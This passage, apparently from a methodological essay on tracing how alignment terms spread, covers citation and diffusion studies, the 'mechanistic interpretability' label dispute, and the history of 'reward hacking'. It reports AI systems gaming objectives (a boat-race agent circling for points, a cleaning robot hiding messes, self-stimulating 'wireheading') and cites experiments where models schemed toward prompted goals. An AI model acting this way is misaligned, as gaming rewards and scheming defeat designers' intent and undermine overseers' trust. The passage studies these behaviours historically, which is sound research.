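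Soni and colleagues then found that a paper's influence score from its first two years predicted its citations in the following three. Among papers published since 2000, those in the top tenth on the second list received about 1.2 times as many later citations as those in the bottom half, after controls for early citations, topic and the score from the first list. In a stricter test, where the program predicted citations for each year's papers from earlier data only, adding the new-sense score gave the lowest error in 13 of 14 years. The gain was small, however. Average error fell from 0.520 to 0.511, and early citations alone gave an error of 0.529.

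Soni and colleagues call this analysis correlational. Good work by famous authors may spread vocabulary early and collect citations later, without either causing the other. They also point to their "closed-world assumption" that earlier events in the data account for all later ones. Their corpus leaves out software, books, social media and papers published elsewhere, so the method may credit a "fast follower", the first paper inside the corpus to take up an idea from outside it. Omitting the forums from the corpus would make this a serious problem for alignment terms.

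A constant base rate can also make the statistical model overestimate influence between papers. Suppose that uses of "reward hacking" jump from 2 to 12 in a year because a popular AI model has started to cheat on its tests in public. Since the base rate can't rise, the statistical model has to attribute most of the ten extra uses to papers that had recently used the phrase. The document influence model similarly mistakes common causes for influence. A researcher who knew the date of the event could let the base rate change at that point, but only for events that somebody had thought to look for.

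### Causal discovery and forecasting

Some researchers try to infer causes from the historical record using causal discovery, a family of methods that search for the diagram of causes and effects that best fits a set of observations, without any experiment. In 2023, Pramanick and colleagues applied it to the history of natural language processing, the branch of AI that works with text and speech. According to *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024), they identified the tasks, datasets and similar entities that causally shaped the field's important stages.

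The reliability of such a diagram depends on assumptions that usually can't be checked against the data. The standard algorithms assume that every common cause of two measured variables is also measured, that causes don't run in circles, and often that relationships take a particular form, such as linear. These assumptions are hard to meet for research topics. A funder that wants progress on a task may also pay for the dataset, and if the funder isn't among the variables, the algorithm may draw an arrow between the dataset and the task, in either direction. Circles are also common, since researchers build datasets for popular tasks and then take up tasks because datasets exist. The diagram is best treated as a shortlist of links to investigate.

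Forecasting requires weaker assumptions and supports a weaker conclusion. In *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) trained a program on pairs of concepts that appear together in quantum computing papers. It used the variety of work those papers cited to predict how each pair would spread over the next five years, and explained up to 78 percent of the variation in how widely a pair reached papers about other concepts. The continued use of the pair itself was largely unpredictable after a correction for the growth of the field, but it was easy to predict in research on neural implants.

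A forecast could serve as a baseline, though it isn't evidence of a cause. Carvalho uses James March's definition of influence as the gap between what one could have predicted and what happened. If a program could forecast a subject's spread from the literature as it stood just before somebody coined a term for it, any spread beyond that forecast might be due to the term. Maillart and colleagues' model can't currently be used for this, because it only covers pairs that already appear in at least five papers a year.

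### Contact and similarity

The most natural evidence of exposure is that people connected to the coiners of a term used it more than other people did. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show why this is hard to interpret. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him, which is contagion. Or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller-coasters, and the same thrill-seeking may have led both to jump. This is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. A third possibility is that both jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

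These explanations make different predictions about what happens if somebody holds Joey back. But usually nobody runs that experiment, and Shalizi and Thomas prove that the record of who knew whom and who did what when can't generally be used to distinguish the first two explanations.

1. Each researcher has interests that the data don't record.
2. Those interests affect who collaborates with whom.
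3. They also affect which terms a researcher uses.
4. So if Joey used a term last year, he probably has the relevant interest. His collaborator Ian then probably has it too, and Ian is more likely to use the term this year.

A researcher's use of a term can depend statistically on a collaborator's earlier use even if the collaborator had no effect on them. The dependence can be large enough that many people would take it for contagion, as an invented example shows. Half of a group of researchers care about faulty rewards, and each of them has a 40 percent chance of using "reward hacking" in any year. The rest each have a 5 percent chance. Nobody learns the phrase from anybody else, but 90 percent of collaborations are between researchers in the same half. A researcher whose collaborator used the phrase last year then has about a 33 percent chance of using it this year, compared with 19 percent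 for one whose collaborator did not.

Adjusting for what Ian did last year doesn't solve the problem, nor does adding more people to the network or assuming that all the relationships are linear. Looking at one-sided friendships, as Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler did in a study of obesity, doesn't solve it either. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run only from Joey to Ian, whereas shared circumstances should affect both equally. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can arise when people who are named differ systematically from those who name them, and the hidden trait relates to behaviour differently in different parts of the network. Citations are nearly always one-sided, and heavily cited authors do differ from the people who cite them, so the direction of a citation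 doesn't solve the problem.

It would help to measure the hidden interests, or at least the part of them that shapes either the ties or the vocabulary. Researchers leave a better record of their interests than most people do, in their earlier papers. No statistical test can settle whether that record is complete enough, so the decision requires judgement about the field. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics, and point out that an unrecorded trait could still account for some of the apparent contagion.

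They also describe Felix Elwert and Christakis's approach of finding a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but can't have influenced him. For terms, this could be a future collaborator, someone who first wrote with Ian only after he had used the phrase. If future collaborators' earlier use of the phrase predicts Ian's as well as past collaborators' use does, the ties probably reflect shared interests. The comparison is imperfect because two people may talk for years before they publish together.

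### Network distance and new biomedical terms

Cheng and Weinberg (2021), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, used exposure to study the spread of terms. They searched biomedical titles and abstracts for words and phrases of up to three words that first appeared between 1980 and 2008, and kept the most-mentioned 0.01 percent of each year's new terms. A term's originators were the researchers who wrote the first articles to contain it. For every other researcher who had published on a subject in common with them, Cheng and Weinberg measured the distance to the nearest originator through co-authorships in the year the term first appeared and the two years before. A former co-author of an originator is at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author at distance 2, and so on. These co-authorships predate the term's spread, so its success can't have caused them.

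The outcome was use of the term within five years in an article that no originator co-authored. Without this restriction, an originator who put the term into a joint paper would count as having persuaded the co-authors.

The statistical model had a fixed effect for every term and every researcher, meaning a separate constant that absorbs whatever stays the same about each one. The term effects control for some terms being more useful than others, and the researcher effects control for some people adopting every new term. With these controls, the model estimates whether a given researcher was more likely to adopt terms whose originators were close to them.

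Adoption was clearly more likely at shorter distances. Across 7.6 million pairs of terms and researchers, about 0.1 percent ended in adoption. Researchers at distance 1 were 2.48 percentage points more likely to adopt a term than those more than five steps away. At distances 2, 3 and 4, the differences were 0.88, 0.24 and 0.06 points. The fixed effects hardly changed these numbers. A large share of adopters were still at moderate distances, because many more researchers are there.

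The two sets of fixed effects don't control for how relevant a particular term is to a particular person. A researcher who has just written a paper with an originator probably works on the same problem and may need the term more than a stranger would. Cheng and Weinberg say their distance estimates likely combine a causal effect with relevance that falls with distance, which is the same problem Shalizi and Thomas describe.

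Most terms in the study had several originators, so the nearest one was a woman for some researchers and a man for others. Men one or two steps away in the network were less likely to adopt the same term if their nearest originator was a woman. It's hard to see why the originator's sex would matter if network distance only measured shared subject matter, unless the men and women on a team tend to work on different parts of the subject. The result suggests that personal contact, and how seriously people take the person they know, have some effect beyond shared subject matter.

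### Hiring and the spread of topics

People also carry topics with them when they change jobs. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) looked at whether computer science departments in the United States and Canada took up new topics by hiring. Experts listed keywords for five topics, and the team searched for them in the titles of about 200,000 publications by 2,583 professors, checking the matches by hand. They attributed a department's adoption of a topic to hiring only if the first person there to publish on it was a newcomer who already worked on it.

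Of 241 adoptions, 88 (37 percent) came through hiring. To see what to expect by chance, the researchers kept each professor's publication years, shuffled the titles among all the papers, and counted again.

| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modeling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
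| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Only deep learning showed no significant difference. Morgan and colleagues suggest that it was so popular that many professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it, although their incomplete data might also have hidden an effect. "Reward hacking" seems likely to have spread in the same way, since anyone who trains a model can run into the problem.

The shuffled baseline is easy to beat because it scatters each professor's subjects, so a topic will exceed it whenever professors keep working on what they worked on before. The results also don't show whether a department changed direction because of the person it hired, or hired that person because it had already decided to enter the subject. The newcomer is doing the same work as before in a different department, so influence in the sense used here depends on whether the existing staff changed what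 they did after the newcomer arrived. A version for alignment could follow researchers who move from the laboratory that coined a term to another one, exclude everything they write, and compare their new colleagues' vocabulary before and after the move with that of similar laboratories that hired somebody else.

Morgan and colleagues also simulated ideas spreading like an epidemic along the hiring network. In the simulation, ideas from prestigious universities spread faster and further than equally good ideas from elsewhere. If this also happens in practice, a term's wide spread is weaker evidence of its merit when it was coined at a famous laboratory than when it was coined at an obscure one.

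### An exposure that comes close to chance

The best way around the problem of similarity is to find people whose exposure to an idea depended on something unrelated to their interests. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with records of 551,000 invitations to review manuscripts from a leading medical journal between 2012 and 2022. People who agreed to review were already citing the author more than others did, so Wang and colleagues set them aside. They compared the 247,000 who clicked a link to decline, and had probably seen the title and abstract, with the 204,000 who never answered and probably hadn't.

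Before the invitation, the two groups cited the manuscript's corresponding author at nearly the same rate. Afterward, the people who had clicked cited that author about 14 percent more often than the others, or 12 percent more with further controls. The absolute difference was tiny, about 0.002 extra citations per person per year.

Clicking is still a choice, and people who answer email may differ from people who ignore it. So Wang and colleagues also used the day the journal sent the invitation. People answer less email at weekends, so weekend invitees were less likely to see the abstract. If the day is otherwise unrelated to whom the recipient later cites, any difference in citations between weekday and weekend invitees must come from exposure. This gave an estimate of 0.0288 extra citations a year, more than ten times the first estimate.

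Wang and colleagues think hidden differences made the first estimate too small, but the second looks too large to me. The people who never answered cited the author only about 0.015 times a year after the invitation, so the estimate would mean that glancing at an abstract nearly tripled the rate. The method divides the gap in citations by the gap in exposure, which magnifies the effect of any other difference between weekday and weekend invitations, such as which editors work on Saturdays. A modest effect of exposure seems well supported, though its size is uncertain.

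This study measured citations, but the same design would work for the use of terms. A researcher would take manuscripts whose abstracts contain a distinctive new phrase, exclude invitees who had already used it, and count how many in each group used it over the next five years. Phrases that weren't in the manuscript would serve as a check, because exposure to the manuscript shouldn't affect their use.

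People rarely adopt any particular term, so the effect of exposure is hard to detect. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the unexposed group would use the phrase, which is the rate Cheng and Weinberg found for their terms, and that exposure raises this by 14 percent, to 0.114 percent. At the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 850,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Wang and colleagues had about 250,000 per group over ten years of a large journal. The design could therefore show that exposure spreads new terms in general if it pooled hundreds of phrases, but it could not show this for "goal misgeneralization" alone.

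### Which rival explanations survive

An exposure study of that kind would rule out two of the rival explanations for a rising curve, growth of the literature and common causes, because both affect the exposed and the unexposed alike. Timing alone rules out less. It can show that a supposed source came too late, and a researcher who uses shares rather than counts can allow for growth. But if an outside event reaches a forum in one month and the conferences nine months later, the forum will appear to lead even if it had no influence on them. Studies of networks and hiring rule out more than timing but less than an exposure study, and how much depends on how well one knows why the people were connected.

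Semantic drift survives all of these designs unless somebody separates the senses of the term, as Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein did for single words.

Even in a perfect experiment, relabeling would remain possible, with researchers adopting a new term without changing their work. Suppose a journal sent an abstract containing "reward hacking" to a random half of a thousand researchers, and the exposed half used the phrase twice as often afterward. The abstract would have changed their vocabulary, but it might not have changed their experiments. Searching for the phrase would not settle this, so someone would have to read the papers and record a different outcome, such as whether the exposed researchers began testing their models for the problem.

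## Checking whether the same word means the same work

Readers need a consistent way to record how each author uses the term. Social scientists call this coding. One reader assigns each passage to one of a few categories using written definitions, and a second reader codes the same passages independently so they can compare answers.

### Coding the uses of a term

For a technical term, four categories go a long way.

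- **Problem studied:** the authors run experiments on the thing the term names, or prove something about it.
- **Method:** the term names a tool or procedure the authors use, such as a reward-hacking monitor.
- **Motivation:** the authors mention the term to explain why some other work is worth doing.
- **Related work only:** the term occurs in a survey of the literature, and the paper would be the same without it.

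In this invented example, the number of papers containing a term has grown sixfold.

| Role of the term | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Problem studied | 20 | 48 |
| Method | 4 | 12 |
| Motivation | 8 | 84 |
| Related work only | 8 | 96 |
| All papers with the term | 40 | 240 |

The number of papers that study the problem has grown only 2.4-fold. Most of the growth comes from papers that mention the problem but study something else. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 240 papers would be enough to estimate the share of each kind to within about 10 percentage points.

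In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) built a scheme of this kind for citations. Two trained annotators coded every citation in 52 computational linguistics papers and settled their disagreements, then added passages chosen to contain more of the rare categories. Of the 1,969 citations, 1,021 only gave background, 365 marked something the citing paper used, 98 gave a motivation, and 22 marked work that the paper extended. The annotators also recorded whether each citation was essential to understanding the paper's contribution or only positioned the paper in its field. Nearly all the "uses" citations were essential, while 93 percent of the motivation citations only positioned the paper.

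The team then trained a program to do the coding. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while labeling every citation as background scored 0.33. One of its typical mistakes, which a hurried human would also make, is to miss evidence in a neighboring sentence. For example, a paper describes ImageNet, a large image database, in a sentence that looks like background, but the sentence before it shows that the paper's own dataset was built from ImageNet. Coders therefore need the surrounding paragraph, and for a term like "reward hacking" they probably need the methods section as well. They also need to code which sense of the term a paper uses, since "reward hacking" now has two.

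Researchers can also ask authors what they meant by a term. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation studies from 2006 to 2018, divides the literature into studies that analyse the text around citations and studies that survey or interview citing authors. According to the review, results from different studies aren't comparable because their categories, methods and datasets differ so much, so researchers tracing a term should apply the same codebook to every year.

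For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for about an hour each. Several of the team first labelled the transcripts independently in their own words, then agreed on a common list of codes. A team member who had not been at the interview applied the codes. Interviewees said that after each important paper, many people apply its method to one task after another, which one interviewee called following the bandwagon. This still changes people's work, even when the work is dull, because they are using a method they did not have before.

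Neither coding nor interviewing fully shows what a group would otherwise have done. Relabeling is much easier to detect if the coder also checks, for each paper, whether the last few papers the same group published before it first used the term already measured the same behaviour in the same way. If they did, and the new paper differs only in its title and introduction, the group has relabeled its work.

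### Roles that go with growth and decline

In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) automatically coded 2.4 million abstracts to see whether the role a topic plays in them predicts its rise or decline.

1. They collected 83,559 abstracts whose authors had marked the parts with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", and trained a program to recognise those parts in abstracts without headings. It used seven roles (background, objective, data, design, method, result and conclusion) and labelled 86.6 percent of test sentences correctly.
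2. They fitted a 500-topic model to each of four fields: biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience.
3. They combined the two, which gave the share of each topic's appearances that fell in each role.
4. They sorted topics by the shape of their popularity from 1991 to 2010, after dividing by the size of the field, and kept those that clearly grew or declined.

Their program predicted whether a topic would grow or decline with 72.1 percent accuracy, using only the topic's roles in the first five years. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 56.1 percent accurate. Topics that appeared often as data or methods tended to grow, and topics that appeared often as results tended to decline. In neuroscience, opioid drugs already appeared mainly as results and background in the early 1990s, and research on them shrank. Stem cells began to appear often in those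 roles only towards the end of the period, after years of growth. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that a topic yielding many results is probably at its peak.

The pattern is useful but limited. In an easier test, where the program also saw the last five years, it was right about 83.3 percent of applied physics topics, compared with 81.6 percent for guessing. A large background share pointed to decline, but a growing one pointed to growth. These results are also for topics, which can contain many terms. *Predicting Concept-based Research Trends with Rhetorical Framing* (Yu, Pan and colleagues, 2018) moved closer to term tracing by using individual concepts.

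For questions of influence, the distinction between method and background matters more than the forecast. A paper that uses an earlier paper's technique would have needed a substitute without it, while a paper that mentions a topic as background might have been almost the same without the mention.

### One phrase with changing contents

Coding by role assumes that the term refers to the same thing throughout. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* tests this for "language model" by tracking both the general phrase and specific model names through 7,650 papers from ten NLP conferences between 2020 and 2023. The share of papers using the general phrase or its abbreviations rose from 35 to 84 percent.

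Its meaning in those papers changed even faster. At one large conference in 2020, BERT (a 2018 model) and its descendants made up 55 percent of mentions of specific models. Three years later they made up 25 percent, and the GPT family made up 30 percent. The models in use at conferences three years apart overlapped by only 24 to 31 percent, measured by Jaccard similarity, where 100 percent means the two sets are identical.

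Authors also used the phrase for different models at the same time. Among the papers that used it most, the BERT family's share fell from 56 to 19 percent between 2020 and 2023. Among those that used it least, the family kept more than 40 percent. So two 2023 papers might make the same claim about "language models" when one tested ChatGPT and the other tested a model five years old.

From 2022, authors also used the general phrase more often than the growing number of papers would explain, and by the end of 2023 their use was 168 percent above that level. They did not name a larger number of specific models, so they were writing more about language models in general with roughly the same amount of evidence about particular ones. The study suggests applying the same analysis to "safety" and "fairness".

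Alignment researchers have used "scheming" in two ways. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A year later the evaluation group Apollo Research used it in experiments where models schemed in pursuit of a goal that the researchers had put in the prompt. A search for the word counts both uses, though evidence of one behavior is fairly weak evidence of the other.

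### Words shared by policymakers and researchers

Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) looked for the same problem between two communities in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another man knows what his favourite word means. The paper comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also produced the keyword list for safety research discussed earlier. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords from a risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. About 14 percent of the papers contained at least one.

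For each keyword, they then reviewed the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021, 650 in all, and compared how those papers used the keyword with how NIST uses it.

| Keyword | Usage in the 50 most cited papers |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Nearly all matched NIST's meaning |
| Resilience | Two-thirds matched; the rest used AI to make something else resilient |
| Safety | About half matched; the rest used AI to make something else safer |
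| Security | About half used AI for security problems, and eight more mentioned security in passing |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds were technical, as in "inductive bias"; a third concerned racial or gender bias |

One of the "safety" papers describes a program that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. The paper uses the word correctly, but it isn't about whether AI systems are safe.

These proportions are rough. Highly cited papers aren't typical, and Probasco and colleagues say they don't claim the papers represent the whole. Even a random sample of 50 papers would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Their summary also describes the uses of "bias" as evenly split, which doesn't match the two-thirds in their detailed account. Still, if the true share for "safety" is anywhere near half, a policymaker who relied on the rising count of safety papers would greatly overestimate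 the attention going to the problem they had in mind.

People can also widen a term on purpose. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI and a research agenda. The agenda covered liability for self-driving cars and the effect of automation on jobs as well as the control of machines far more capable than people. According to one account, advocates of "AI safety" broadened the phrase around this time to gain legitimacy. Many AI researchers found worries about superintelligence eccentric, and a broader subject let them take part without sharing those worries.

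The motive is plausible but hard to establish from published papers. The effect on a count is easier to see, because once the phrase covers the robustness of image classifiers, a great deal of existing work counts as AI safety research. A coder could check whether the new label later changed the work by comparing each researcher's papers from before and after they adopted the phrase.

### The case of "mechanistic interpretability"

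The best-documented dispute about a label in this field concerns interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020.

At that time interpretability mostly meant saliency methods, which highlight the pixels in an image that most affect a model's answer. Many researchers had begun to doubt them. Olah has said he coined the phrase to distinguish his own approach from these methods. His approach, circuit analysis, works out how connected groups of neurons compute something. Researchers from the project later moved to Anthropic and used the phrase heavily there. Their 2021 definition compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

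Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use by 2024.

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

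Suppose a 2019 paper by computational linguists reports that some neurons tend to be active when a sentence has a plural subject. The paper only reports a correlation, so it meets the broad technical definition but not the narrow one. It also meets the broad cultural definition but not the narrow one, because its authors come from the wrong community. The size of the field in 2019 therefore depends heavily on which definition is used.

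NLP researchers had been publishing many papers on the insides of language models since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and was immediately one of the most popular at its conferences, and by 2020 the main conference had a track for the subject. They studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, and the roles of single neurons. They also used probing, which trains a small classifier on a network's internal activations to find out what information is there. In 2021 Olah and his collaborators turned from vision models to language models, and many others did the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods in language directly continued an existing field, and that the newcomers mostly did not engage with it.

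Their evidence includes the histories of two techniques. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value on a different input and observes how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic and the paper it credited as non-mechanistic. The sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler parts, became a central tool of the new community in 2023, but NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018. Several NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing or rediscovering things.

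Many of the same NLP researchers then adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability." Saphra and Wiegreffe say they did so for social and financial reasons, because students need advisors and funders need people to fund. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free pizza. Using the phrase signalled that a researcher was part of that community. If a group adopted the phrase but its experiments stayed the same, this was relabeling in the sense used here.

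How much of it was relabeling is unknown. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on named papers, forum posts and public remarks, and they did not code a sample of papers that took up the phrase. Both had also published in the older tradition, so they have a stake in the dispute they describe. Still, they call the approach crucial and novel within computer vision, credit the new community with interpretability's popularity, and say that its circuit framework also inspires NLP researchers. They also report that promising results with sparse autoencoders at Anthropic in 2023 led to a lot of follow-up work. That work is a better candidate for influence than any number of new titles.

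The newcomers can reply that the 2021 definition set the unusual aim of recovering the whole computation in readable form, and that the work produced a result, the discovery of induction heads. An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Earlier work had described single attention heads that behaved predictably. The research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together, and by Saphra and Wiegreffe's own account it excited the NLP researchers too. Nanda's guide made a vaguer claim, that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which doesn't help anyone sort papers.

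Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) favour the mechanistic approach in their review, *Unboxing the Black Box*. They report the newcomers' argument that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. They think the clash proved productive because it pushed both sides to re-examine and combine their methods. They also propose another definition, in which the field studies a network's inner computations and translates them into algorithms people can understand.

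Kowalska and Kwaśnicka disagree with Saphra and Wiegreffe, arguing that academia has not broadly adopted the label "mechanistic". They searched three databases. In one of them, Web of Science, they found 23 publications from 2024 that used the full phrase "mechanistic interpretability", up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. These numbers are tiny for a field that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as the main source of growth in interpretability. The two views may be compatible, since much of the work appeared on forums that Web of Science doesn't cover. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this problem "exclusion", a term they also use for the many relevant papers that never use the phrase. They call the opposite problem "broadness". Biologists and physicists use mechanistic models too, so the search also returned unrelated papers, including one about brain tumours.

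The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has continued to change. Practitioners now often apply the term to any use of a model's weights or activations to understand its behaviour, much like the broad technical definition, and call the original programme "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Readers of an old claim that mechanistic interpretability would catch deceptive models therefore have to work out which programme the claim refers to.

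### Taking up a label for its rewards

The same incentives exist outside research. In 2013 Nina Granqvist, Stine Grodal and Jennifer Woolley published a study of how companies used the label "nanotechnology" when it was attracting money and attention. They interviewed executives, so they could ask why companies used the label as well as how. Some executives deliberately claimed it, some kept their distance, and others hedged by associating themselves with it loosely.

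A count of companies calling themselves nanotechnology firms could therefore include a firm with little connection to the field and miss one that worked at the nanoscale every day but expected the label to harm it. Studies of research papers should likewise record the label and the work separately. The invented table above codes only papers that contain the term. A fuller study would also sample papers on the same subject without it, and ask their authors whether they had avoided the term or never come across it.

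### How a name could change research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about the boundary of AI safety suggests that relabeling may also change later research. A good name could do this even if the paper that introduced it contained no new finding.

A shared term makes related papers easier to find. Suppose ten groups have each described a model cheating on its objective, under ten different names. A student who finds one paper has no easy way to find the other nine. Once everyone uses the same phrase, one search returns all ten, and the student may notice a common cause that none of the groups could see. But a name can also hide earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their literature on language models in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who follow these guides may never see earlier papers.

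Names also help newcomers find a field. A student can apply to work on mechanistic interpretability, and a funder can announce a programme in it, far more easily than if there were only scattered studies of what neurons do. In 2019 the submission keywords of AAAI, a large AI conference, included two of the terms that Probasco and colleagues tracked, and by 2021 they included ten. Authors must choose from these keywords, so the list affects the count directly, and people may also infer from it which subjects the conference will welcome.

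The last step in the argument, that a named problem is easier to build a benchmark for, has the least evidence behind it. The older NLP researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered how shared tests changed their field after the Penn Treebank appeared in 1993. People began competing to raise their scores on the same data. One interviewee said that comparing results really brought people together, while others regretted the loss of riskier work that did not score well at first. But a dataset and funders who demanded measurable progress caused these changes, rather than a name.

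Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Dated records of how a benchmark began, such as proposals, early drafts or interviews with its builders, showing that they started from the named concept and had not already planned the test.
- A comparison of failures that were equally well documented at some date, where one received a catchy name and another did not. If the named ones later attracted more tests and more first-time authors, the name may have helped. People also name the things they already expect to matter, so the pairs would need similar growth beforehand.
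- Reference lists from before and after the name appeared. If the name makes scattered work findable, papers should begin to cite groups they had previously ignored, including groups that published before the name existed.
- An experiment on readers. Researchers would see the same abstract with or without the new term and say whether they would read the paper or build on it. Random assignment would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the findings, at least for a first impression.

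Reference lists are probably the easiest place to start, because databases already hold them. Mechanistic interpretability would be a hard test. If the label joined the two communities, newer papers should cite more of the NLP work from 2016 to 2020 over time. If they don't, the label has grouped new work together without making the older work easier to find.

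## Reward hacking and specification gaming: a history of the two terms

Programs exploited badly written objectives long before anyone coined either term, so the terms are a good test case for relabeling. Each early report described the behavior in the vocabulary of its own field.

### Before the names

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to discover heuristics, or useful rules of thumb. In 1981 the program won the US championship of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleet was mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the rest. In 1983 Lenat presented Eurisko in a journal as a program that learns new heuristics. People now cite it as an early case of specification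 gaming, which is a slightly odd fit because the program met Lenat's objective of winning and went against only the intentions of the game's designers.

In a 1998 paper, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal, but at first didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. Randløv and Alstrøm treated this as a difficulty with shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards for partial progress.

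A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when shaping is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. They proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and that any other form may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lap takes the rider 20 metres towards the goal and 20 metres back. If the rider earns 1 for each metre gained and loses nothing for each metre lost, a lap is worth 20, and the rider can go round forever. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a lap is worth 20 − 20 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell called failures of this kind "bugs" in reward shaping. The field therefore had a diagnosis, a proof and a remedy for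 one form of reward hacking seventeen years before the term became known.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best, had their own stories of this kind. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolved circuit that was supposed to produce a regular signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Most of these stories circulated by word of mouth until Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020, "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution."

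Theorists wrote about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. The word alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Economists had Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The older terms stayed in use after the new ones appeared. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gave wireheading, delusion boxes and misspecified reward functions as common reasons for calling reinforcement learning unsafe. A delusion box lets a simulated agent alter its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well.

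### "Reward hacking" in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "avoiding reward hacking" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. It defined reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that "formally maximizes" an objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes. If its designers reward it for using bleach, because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot might pour the bleach down the drain.

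Amodei and colleagues treated reward hacking as a known problem. They called it a generalization of wireheading, retold the story of the circuit that became a radio, and cited earlier research on delusion boxes and on advertising systems that distort their own feedback. Their contribution was to argue that these cases belong together and that bad objectives have general causes machine learning researchers can study, rather than being isolated mistakes by individual designers. They named six causes, including partial views of the world, complicated systems and Goodhart's law, and proposed ten possible defences. They also asked for experiments, because earlier work had been mostly theoretical.

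Nobody appears to have documented an earlier use of "reward hacking" in this sense. Later authors, such as Parris (2026) in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, trace it to the paper by Amodei and colleagues, who don't claim to have invented the phrase. Somebody may well have used it earlier in a talk or a forum post.

The term was not used consistently at first, even by the people who coined it. Later in 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark published the field's best-known example of the problem in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*. An agent learning a boat-racing game scored more by circling and collecting power-ups than by finishing the course, and its scores were on average 20 percent higher than human players'. The post refers readers to *Concrete Problems*, but its title uses "faulty reward functions" instead of "reward hacking".

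DeepMind researchers used a third name, "reward gaming", in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems. They cite the boat-race post for this problem. The set also includes side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift, so it covers four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The researchers cite that paper for side effects, and work from 2009 and 2014 for the other two. The overlap makes it likely that *Concrete Problems* influenced which environments the team built, but a search for "reward hacking" in the list of problems would miss this influence.

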